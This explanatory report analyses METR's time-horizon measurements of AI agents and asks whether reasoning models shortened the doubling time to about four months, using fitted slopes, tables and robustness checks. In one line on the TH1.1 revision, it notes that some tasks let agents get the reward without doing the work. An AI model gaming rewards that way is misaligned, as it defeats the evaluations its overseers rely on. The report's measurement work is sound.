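# Did AI agents' time horizons start doubling every four months? The evidence from the 2024–2025 reasoning models

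## Time horizons, doubling times and reasoning models

An AI agent's time horizon measures how long a task it can complete, with length defined as the working time a skilled person needs. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, published the first measurements in March 2025 and found that the time horizons of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Trends that start in 2023 or 2024 are faster, with a doubling every three to four and a half months. This faster period overlaps with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024. Whether reasoning models changed the pace of progress or only landed somewhat above a continuing older trend is still in dispute.

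### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a percentage score, are poor measures of progress over many years. Models soon answer nearly every question correctly, a harder test replaces the old one, and the two sets of scores can't be joined into one trend. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a Second Thoughts blog essay on METR's result, starts from this problem. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), avoids it by putting every task on one scale, the time a person takes to complete it.

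Their first task suite, TH1, has 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps of a programmer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks taking between one minute and 30 hours. In one of them, the agent has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, which takes a person about 56 minutes. The remaining seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, compared with 14 in TH1.

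METR measured human times by paying professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks against the clock. It took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two. Some tasks have no usable human attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that researchers estimated the times of 21 tasks in TH1 and that an expert's value was used for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1.

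The AI agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. Each agent tries each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a curve for that agent, which relates the probability of success, p, to the human time of the task, t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

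The fitting procedure chooses the two numbers h and β that make the observed passes and failures as probable as possible, and it gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. A task whose human time t equals h therefore has a predicted success rate of 50%, which makes h the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms the formula rearranges to

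p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

The left side is the odds of success. When β is 1, doubling the length of the task halves the odds.

A hypothetical agent attempts ten 15-minute tasks, ten one-hour tasks and ten four-hour tasks, eight times each. It succeeds in 64 of 80 runs (80%) on the 15-minute tasks, 40 of 80 (50%) on the one-hour tasks and 16 of 80 (20%) on the four-hour tasks. Its success rate is 50% at one hour, so h is 60 minutes. On the 15-minute tasks, the odds of success are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and h/t is also 4, so β is 1. With these values, the curve predicts odds of 1/4, or a 20% success rate, at four hours, which matches the counts. Real results scatter around the curve, and the fit is a compromise among all the tasks.

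The same two numbers also give the task length for any other success rate. As METR states it in a note of March 2026 on its modelling assumptions, the horizon at success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), and at 80% this becomes

80% time horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

The invented agent's 80% horizon is 60 × 1/4 = 15 minutes. A second agent might also pass half of its one-hour runs, but only 70% of its 15-minute runs and as many as 30% of its four-hour runs. Its β is about 0.61, and its 80% horizon is about six minutes. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can thus differ a good deal in reliability. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.8 and 1.

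A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation posts new results. The 50% success rate is also an average, and an agent's chances can differ widely between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is a newcomer to the project, closer to a freelance contractor than to an employee who knows the code. Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine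 learning or cybersecurity, so applying the figure to other work requires separate evidence.

### From time horizons to a doubling time

Release dates play no part in fitting the curve. Nguyen and Fithian stress this: any growth over time is something the data happen to show, and the formula does not build it in. To see the growth, METR puts each model's release date on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its time horizon on the vertical axis, then draws the best straight line through the frontier models, meaning those whose horizon at release was longer than that of every earlier model. On such a chart a straight line is exponential growth. If D is the doubling time, the line is

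log₂ h = a + (date)/D

where a is a constant, so the line rises by one unit, a doubling, every D months. Growth over a year is then 2^(12/D) with D in months. A doubling time of seven months gives 2^1.7, or about 3.3 times a year. Four months gives exactly three doublings, which is 8 times a year. METR's fit to models released since 2024, from January 2026, gives 89 days, and that works out at 2^4.1, about 17 times a year. Small changes in the doubling time make large differences to a forecast, because the doubling time sits in the exponent.

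Kwa and colleagues' result for 2019 to 2025 is the baseline for any claim of a speedup. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025, had one of about 50 minutes. That is a factor of 1,500, or ten and a half doublings in six years, at just under seven months each. In the later version of the paper, which also covers OpenAI's o3, the fitted line gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days. Individual horizons are much less certain than the doubling time, because unusually easy or hard tasks at some length shift all the models' horizons up or down together and have little effect on the slope.

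Forecasts of time horizons depend on which trend is extended. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher now at METR, recalls that the longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, and that the 2019–2025 pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median guess to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster. A four-month doubling time would have given about 40 hours from the same starting point.

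### What changed with o1-preview, o1 and o3

Until 2024, developers improved language models mostly by training larger networks on more text and then fine-tuning them to follow instructions. Users could ask these models to reason step by step, but training had done little to make that reasoning good. In this report, a reasoning model is one trained with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to write a long chain of thought (intermediate text) before answering. OpenAI released o1-preview, which was trained to do this, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could also use tools such as web search while reasoning.

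In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or coding tasks with unit tests. Training then makes the kinds of output that passed the check more likely. No person has to judge the attempts, so developers can run very large numbers of them.

Agentic training applies reinforcement learning to tasks with many steps. The model runs a command, reads the output, edits a file and tries again, often receiving a reward only at the end. It can still earn the reward after making a mistake if it notices and corrects it.

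One improvement was in recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 failed runs by o1. The agent kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of the GPT-4 failures, but in only two of the o1 failures. The number of runs in which the agent gave up too early, however, rose from 8 to 16. The samples are small, and o1 was failing on harder tasks, since it had passed many of those that GPT-4 failed. The comparison describes how the agents' behaviour differed, but it cannot isolate the training method as the cause.

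Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025 all major general-purpose models went through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and that the gains had come largely without larger training runs. The gains were most striking where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, similarly notes that the three metrics on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify correctness. METR also scores its tasks automatically, so the new training may have raised time horizons more than it improved models' ability at work that a program can't score.

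### Slope change, level shift or scatter

Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and concluded that the trend "may" have become faster. A faster trend is one of several possible explanations for one or a few high points.

A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate. If reasoning models opened a continuing source of improvement, the doubling time itself would fall, say from seven months to four, and new models would rise further above the old trend line with every release. A level shift is a one-off jump. Teaching models to reason might have doubled time horizons once, after which growth continued at the old rate along a line parallel to the first. Under the scatter reading, the trend did not change. Models always fall somewhat above or below the line, a few in a row fell above it, and later ones should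 fall on both sides.

The table follows each reading from the same invented start, a 40-minute time horizon in month zero.

| Reading | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter around one line, doubling every 7 months | 2.2 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Level shift: one extra doubling, then every 7 months | 4.4 hours | 14 hours |
| Slope change: doubling every 4 months | 5.3 hours | 43 hours |

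After one year, the time horizons predicted by a level shift and by a slope change differ by about a fifth. That is far less than the error on a single time horizon, which METR says is often a factor of two in either direction. After two years the predictions differ by a factor of three, but the larger one is then beyond the range of TH1.1, because METR calls measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

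Random scatter in the estimates is also harder to rule out as the cause of the apparent acceleration than the figures alone suggest. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). The GPT-5 figure is higher than METR's first estimate. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon doubled 3.3 times in 21 months, or once every 6.3 months. From o1 to GPT-5, it doubled 2.2 times in eight months, or once every 3.7 months, which looks like a clear break in the trend. But if GPT-5's true horizon were 90 minutes, it would have doubled only 1.2 times in those eight months, or once every 6.8 months. An error of that size on one model alone is less likely than the separate confidence intervals imply, since much of the error is common to all the models. Writing about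 the still higher and much noisier estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model of February 2026, Lee could not tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a "statistical artifact".

A series of level shifts can also look like a slope change. Suppose reasoning gave one jump in time horizons, agentic training a second a year later, and some further technique a third. On METR's chart, the sequence would look just like a steeper line until the techniques ran out. Distinguishing that case from a permanent change of pace takes evidence about what produced the gains and how much more each source can add, as well as the horizons themselves.

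## METR's measurements and the doubling times fitted to them

### The fits of March 2025

The estimate of faster doubling predates the seven-month estimate. In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on only HCAST and RE-Bench, where almost every task takes a person at least a minute. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, time horizons doubled about every six months. A line fitted to only the 2024 models gave a doubling time of about three months.

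The researchers put little weight on either number. Only two of the models dated from 2023, both versions of GPT-4, and the record covered two years and about five doublings, so the error bars were very wide. Moving the starting year by one had halved the doubling time. They concluded that "any extrapolation into the future would not be robust".

GPT-3 fails every task that takes a person more than a minute, so a suite that starts at one minute can't measure it or GPT-2. To extend the record, Kwa and colleagues wrote the 66 single-step software tasks, the shortest of which takes a person under two seconds, and finished them before running any model on them. They could then measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and take the series back to 2019. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the trend fitted to all six years had a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. The trend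 fitted to the 2023–2025 models on the longer tasks had a doubling time of 191 days, and when extended backwards it came close to the older models, which had not been used to fit it. They took this agreement as support for one steady trend. The revised paper, which adds o3, gives 207 days for the long series and 172 for the short one. The short series' doubling time is therefore 17% below the long one's, compared with 10% in the March version.

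On the full suite, including the shortest tasks, the March version gives a doubling time of 104 days (3.4 months) for models released in 2024, and the revised version gives 143 days (4.7 months). Kwa and colleagues also noted that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run line, though the margin was hard to distinguish from noise. The margin remained when they gave partial credit instead of marking each run pass or fail, but they thought partial credit probably exaggerates the slope because longer tasks more often have graded scores. They advised that later work test formally for a change of slope if growth stayed above the long-run line.

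The paper's forecast starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes. One month of full-time work is 167 hours, about eight doublings away. At 218 days per doubling, agents would reach it 4.8 years after o1's release, in the autumn of 2029. At the 2024 fit's 104 days per doubling, they would reach it in 2.3 years, in the spring of 2027.

### o3 and the first "four months"

METR posted its results for o3 and o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model from the same family, on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released both models. METR had revised some of the HCAST tasks by then, but for the trend chart it ran both models on the original versions so that the new points and the March trend line used the same tasks.

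o3's time horizon was 94 minutes, with an interval of 48 to 165. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released seven weeks earlier, had 56. At 207 days per doubling, seven weeks should add a little under a fifth, which would have put o3 at about 66 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was itself above the line already. This is the excess behind the p-value of 0.006 that the revised paper attaches to o3. As a growth rate the step is useless: it works out at a doubling every 68 days, and most of that reflects how close together the two releases were. The models' intervals also overlap a good deal. The ordering is firmer than the overlap implies, however, because both models attempted the same tasks.

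By this time, the previous year's measurements implied a doubling about every three and a half months. If that pace continued from o3, the frontier would pass 16 hours within a year, close to the limit of what the suite could measure. METR's published wording was more guarded. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), a July study of other kinds of work, described a seven-month doubling time, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) similarly said that autonomous capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend".

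The four-month figure therefore began as a hedged remark about models released in 2024, and METR had not adopted it as a new estimate of the trend. In January 2026, METR still described the growth it had measured in 2025 as consistent with historical trends, though the same release gave the fastest doubling time it had yet published.

### Time Horizon 1.1

That release, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), changed the tasks and the software that runs them. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had not passed its quality checks in time for the original paper. It removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty, or agents could get the reward without doing the work. It also moved from its own evaluation platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute. To check whether the move had shifted the results, METR ran three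 models on the new suite under both systems. The horizons under Vivaria and Inspect were 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 minutes for o3.

METR re-measured 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 estimates. Some of the others were no longer available, some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold. The two suites can therefore be compared directly only from 2023 onwards. For the full series METR joined the old estimates of those three early models to the new estimates of the later ones. The release gives these doubling times, with METR's intervals in brackets:

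| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with TH1 values for the three oldest models (no interval) |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days (no interval) | 89 days (no interval) |

The new suite left the doubling time since 2019 about the same but shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. METR attributes the change to revised estimates for models at both ends of the recent period. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower estimates in 2023 and higher ones in 2025 make a trend line that starts in 2023 steeper. They have much less effect on a line that starts in 2019, because its slope depends largely on the three oldest models, which came out long before the others. METR reports that the joined series fits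 a straight line slightly less well than the old one.

METR computes the intervals with a bootstrap, repeating the analysis on many random redraws of its own data. In the original paper it did this 10,000 times, each time drawing task families, then tasks within them, then runs of each task, and refitting the line. The interval is the range that contains most of the resulting doubling times. It measures how much the result would move with a different set of tasks. Because the models are the same in every redraw, it doesn't measure how much the slope depends on the handful of models in each fit.

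TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days is barely inside TH1's interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that the interval describes the variation expected with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1.1 kept 155 of TH1's 170 tasks. The shift is therefore larger than one would expect from task sampling alone, and METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

METR gives no interval for the fits since 2024, which are the fastest and the most quoted. The other rows give a rough idea of how wide one would be. On TH1, the interval extends about 16% either side of the estimate for the full series and 25% for the series since 2023. A fit to a shorter period with fewer models should have a wider interval. On TH1.1, the interval for the series since 2023 is about 21% either side. Applying that percentage to the 89-day figure gives a range of 70 to 107 days, though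 the real interval is probably wider.

### The horizons behind the fits

The next table gives the time horizons in minutes, with METR's intervals in brackets where it published them. The TH1 values for Claude 3 Opus, the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 come from a table in Kwa and colleagues that has no intervals. The rest come from METR's January 2026 release. A dash means neither table has a figure. METR also measured o1-preview on both suites, but the results are in its interactive chart and data files, not in these tables.

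| Model (developer) | Released | Reasoning model | TH1, minutes | TH1.1, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | no | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November version (OpenAI) | November 2023 | no | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | no | 6.4 | – |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | no | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 5 (3–10) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | no | 18 | – |
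| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | yes | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version (Anthropic) | October 2024 | no | 29 | – |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | yes | 39 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | yes | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | yes | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | yes | 109 (48–235) | – |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | yes | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
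| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | yes | 173 (81–411) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | yes | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The table includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 among the reasoning models, although both can also answer without extended reasoning. It gives METR's values as of January 2026. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values, so its current figures differ somewhat from these.

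The intervals widen quickly at the longest time horizons. On TH1, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 21 hours, 4.4 times the estimate, because the suite had so few long tasks. With the longer tasks added in TH1.1, the upper bound fell to 2.3 times the estimate. However, people had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks while being timed, and the human completion times for the other 26 are estimates.

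Much of the steep growth of 2024 came from models without reasoning training. On TH1, the horizon rose from 6.4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March to 29 minutes for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling every 107 days. Over the next thirteen months, up to Claude Opus 4.5, every new frontier model was a reasoning model, and the horizon doubled every 120 days. On these figures, the faster pace began about half a year before o1-preview, and the reasoning models only maintained it.

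That conclusion depends heavily on starting from Claude 3 Opus, which is a low point. Its horizon was shorter than that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4, so it was never strictly a frontier model, although Kwa and colleagues include it in their main fit. From GPT-4's 8.5 minutes to the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the frontier horizon doubled every 198 days. That is the old pace, and the speedup then begins at about the time reasoning models arrive. Dating the change by eye can therefore give either answer, depending on the starting model.

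The period of fast growth also differs between the two suites. On TH1, the horizon doubled every 175 days between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 115 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which looks like an acceleration within the reasoning period. On TH1.1, the doubling times for the same two stretches are 117 and 113 days, so growth was already fast before February 2025 and did not accelerate afterward. Most of the difference comes from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon is 8.5 minutes on TH1 and 3.6 minutes on TH1.1.

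o3 makes the recent pace look slower. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 137 days on TH1 and every 158 days on TH1.1, or between four and a half and just over five months. If o3 was an unusually high point for its date, some of the growth that followed went into catching up with it. These are rates between pairs of models, and the error in either endpoint can move them a long way. A fitted line averages over more models and is steadier, but it averages over the same points.

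### What each "four months" refers to

Three fits give a doubling time close to four months, and they are easy to confuse because people quote the figure without the starting year or the task suite.

The four-month remark in METR's July 2025 study is about 2024, and it is consistent with the doubling times of 104 to 143 days that Kwa and colleagues fitted to that year's models on TH1. In January 2026, METR recomputed a TH1 fit from 2024 onwards, including the 2025 models, and got 109 days, or 3.6 months, which also rounds to four. On TH1.1, the current suite, the fit from 2023 onwards gives 131 days, or 4.3 months. This fit is the best basis for the phrase "four months" because it is the only recent fit on that suite with an interval, roughly 3.5 to 5.3 months. The TH1.1 fit from 2024 onwards gives 89 days, which is closer to three months.

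Readers outside METR sometimes mixed these up. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong about the January release, recalls METR's original remark as a doubling every three to five months and calls it speculative because it rested on only six data points. The post treats the new release as confirmation. The tenfold yearly growth in its title corresponds to a doubling every 110 days, almost exactly the TH1 figure since 2024. The 89 days in the new suite's column would mean about seventeenfold growth a year.

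METR rounds its full-series doubling time of 196 days to seven months, but it is nearer six and a half. Shortening it to 131 days raises annual growth from about 3.6 times to about 6.9 times, a smaller change than the switch from seven months to three that the extreme fits imply. The full series also includes the recent models, which shorten its doubling time, so the period before them is a cleaner baseline. Between GPT-2 in February 2019, at about two seconds, and GPT-4 in March 2023, the horizon doubled every 203 days if GPT-4's value is the 5.4 minutes of TH1 and every 222 days if it is the 3.5 minutes of TH1.1. The doubling time up to GPT-4 was therefore close to seven months on either suite, and the fits that start in 2023 give doubling times between a fifth and two-fifths shorter.

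## How many models carry the faster slope

The claim of a four-month doubling was first based on the six 2024 models that METR had measured: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and o1. Only o1-preview and o1, both from OpenAI, are reasoning models.

METR counts 11 of the 14 models with TH1.1 values as frontier models, compared with 17 of 33 on TH1. Two of the 11 are the 2023 versions of GPT-4, and the second has a horizon 0.1 minutes longer than the first. The other nine determine the fit since 2024, which gives a doubling time of 89 days. METR's January release lists horizons for five of the nine (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5), all built by Anthropic or OpenAI. If both companies adopted the same training method at about the same time, several of the nine points reflect the same event.

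METR also does not test every strong model, because its capacity is limited and it prioritizes evaluations relevant to the risks of autonomous AI. It tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Why records on shared tasks count for less

A frontier model is by definition a record-holder, and records can only go up. If ten models all have a true horizon of 60 minutes, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, then on average about three of the ten will set a record as the results come in (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9). The highest measurement will be about 100 minutes on average. A chart of the records would therefore show growth even though the true horizons were all the same.

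Luck can't explain METR's series as a whole. Among 33 equally good models, chance would produce about four records, and METR found 17, though its preference for testing strong models raises that number. Luck also has little effect on the slope, because a constant upward bias raises the whole line without making it steeper. The bias grows if METR tests more models each year, since the highest of ten noisy measurements tends to exceed the highest of two. With the same error as before, going from two models to ten adds half a doubling, compared with more than six doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

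The shared tasks matter more. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that the leading models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range where METR's data had only 14 tasks. On TH1, four frontier models in a row (o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) had horizons in that range. If a horizon depended on those 14 tasks alone, solving one more would raise the success rate by seven percentage points and, with β at 1, lengthen the horizon by about a third. Each increase from one of those four models to the next was smaller than that. METR's fit also uses shorter and longer tasks, so a single task moves the real estimate less, but the increases still depend on a handful of tasks.

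Repeated attempts at a task add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if an agent's runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts at one task would be all passes or all failures. The actual share is 83%. An agent usually either can do a task or can't, so a sixth attempt adds little information to the first. The tasks also overlap, since the 228 tasks in TH1.1 fall into only 79 families.

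Errors shared by neighbouring models can distort the slope, unlike an error common to every model, which cancels out. If the one-to-four-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI agents, every model that reaches them looks better than it should, and the line bends upwards there for several models in a row. Treating those models as independent confirmations will lead to overconfidence. As a rough guide, if the errors of neighbouring models had a correlation of 0.5, nine models would estimate an average about as precisely as three independent ones.

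### Doubling times between pairs of models

Four frontier models released in 2025 have published TH1.1 values: Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, o3 at 121, GPT-5 at 214 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320. I calculated the doubling time between each pair from their horizons and release dates, since METR did not publish these figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 and o3 on 16 April, 51 days later. The horizon grew by a factor of 121/60, or 2.02, which is log₂(2.02) = 1.01 doublings, so the doubling time is 50 days. The table repeats the calculation for all six pairs.

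| From | To | Days between releases | Growth in horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 51 | 2.02 times | 50 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | 164 | 3.57 times | 89 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 5.33 times | 113 days |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 113 | 1.77 times | 137 days |
| o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 222 | 2.64 times | 158 days |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 1.50 times | 188 days |

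Depending on which of these four models are compared, the doubling time can be under two months or more than six. The doubling times from one record to the next are 50, 137 and 188 days, so on these values growth slowed through 2025. The step to o3 accounted for about two-fifths of the year's growth in less than a fifth of the time.

The slowing is weak evidence, because small errors in the horizon estimates have a large effect over short gaps. If GPT-5's true horizon were 20% lower than METR's estimate, the doubling time in the last row would be about 120 days, and if it were 20% higher, about 340. The same 20% error in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon changes the 113-day figure only to 100 or 127 days, because the gap to Claude Opus 4.5 is longer and the horizon grew much more. A 20% error is modest, since METR's estimate for GPT-5 changed by far more than that between the two suites.

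### The error on a fitted slope

A fitted line uses all the points at once. The standard error of its slope, in doublings per day, is

SE = s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is each model's release date, x̄ is the average date and s is the typical distance of the points from the line, in doublings. To calculate s, one adds up the squared distances, divides by the number of models minus two, and takes the square root. The denominator grows with the number of models and with how widely their dates are spread. A short window is therefore costly. If releases come at a steady rate, halving the window halves the number of models and also halves the spread of their dates, and the standard error rises nearly threefold.

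The five printed frontier values since 2024 can stand in for METR's nine, because an ordinary least-squares line through them has a doubling time of 90 days, close to METR's 89. Adding the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 gives 131 days, the same as METR's fit since 2023. For the five models, s is 0.47 doublings and the denominator is 422 days, so the standard error is 0.0011 doublings per day, about 10% of the slope of 0.0111. With so few points, the 95% interval extends more than three standard errors either side of the slope, which gives doubling times from 68 to 134 days.

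This interval reflects the scatter of the models, whereas METR's published intervals reflect the choice of tasks. It also assumes independent errors, which is doubtful because the models were tested on shared tasks. Four more models would narrow the interval and correlated errors would widen it, but it is hard to know by how much.

### Dropping one model at a time

A leave-one-out check repeats the fit with each model removed in turn. On the five TH1.1 values the results are:

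| Model left out | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 90 days |
| GPT-4o | 120 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 days |
| o3 | 91 days |
| GPT-5 | 91 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81 days |

Leaving out o3, the model that first made the speedup look significant, barely changes the slope because its release date is close to the average. The steep slope depends mostly on GPT-4o, which was released 327 days before the average date and supplies 60% of the sum under the square root, and Claude Opus 4.5, which supplies another 30%. GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model with a horizon of about five minutes. Using METR's six-minute value for GPT-4o from the old software instead changes the doubling time from 90 to 94 days.

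The fit is steadier with more models from 2024. METR published TH1 values for ten frontier models released since 2024, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5. The least-squares line through them has a doubling time of 130 days, with an interval of 114 to 151. Dropping any one model gives a doubling time between 123 days (without GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) and 140 days (without GPT-4o), and no model has more than about a quarter of the total leverage.

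The 130-day doubling time is well above the 109 days that METR reports for TH1 since 2024. The ten values omit o1-preview, but its neighbours in the series had horizons of 18 and 29 minutes, and adding any value between those would change the doubling time by only about three days, so the two fits must also differ in some other way. The 21-day gap between two reasonable treatments of nearly the same data is larger than the effect of removing any one model.

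Errors in the human task times affect the doubling time less than the choice of models does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, including failed human attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The horizons changed a lot (counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%), but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas dropping GPT-4o from the five TH1.1 values changes the doubling time by a third.

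### Where the fit starts

Choosing when a fit starts also determines which models it includes, and the analyst makes that choice after seeing the data. The next table shows fits to the printed TH1.1 frontier values from four starting points. The intervals come from the scatter of the models around each line.

| First model in the fit | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 7 | 131 days | 96–206 |
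| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 6 | 104 days | 82–140 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 | 90 days | 68–134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 4 | 120 days | 66–690 |

The doubling time falls as the start of the fit moves from 2023 into 2024, then rises again. It is shortest when the fit starts in May 2024, at the end of a long flat stretch. If the pace had simply been increasing, the latest start would give the shortest doubling time.

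Over the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the frontier horizon on TH1.1 rose from 3.5 to 5 minutes, about half a doubling. At the long-run pace of 207 days per doubling, it would have reached nearly 15 minutes by May 2024.

From there to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 5 to 320 minutes, which is six doublings in 560 days, or one every 93 days. The old pace would have produced 2.7 of the six. Another 1.5 made up the ground lost on the plateau, and the remaining 1.8 took the frontier to 3.4 times the 95 minutes it would have reached at the old pace from GPT-4. By this reckoning, the plateau explains nearly half of the apparent excess over the old trend. If GPT-4 was unusually good for its date, though, part of the plateau was a return to the trend, and less of the later growth was catching up.

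The earliest models in the fast fit also have the most uncertainty relative to the length of their horizons. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI agents and found that difficulty barely changes as the time a human needs goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's corrected curves substantially change the estimates for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new values lie outside METR's 95% intervals. GPT-4o is in that range, and it affects the fit since 2024 more than any other model does.

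Their analysis does not show that the whole speedup is an artefact. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the points nearly matched METR's original horizons after rescaling. METR's line therefore seems to follow general ability on the task suite fairly well, even where the values in minutes are doubtful.

An analyst can also estimate the date of the change from the data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in METR's series to October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

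### What people made of it at the time

In August 2025, just after GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He had thought it quite possible that much larger reinforcement-learning runs would bring eight-hour horizons by then. Progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, and he thought the data were consistent with a one-time bump at o3 followed by growth closer to the old average. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

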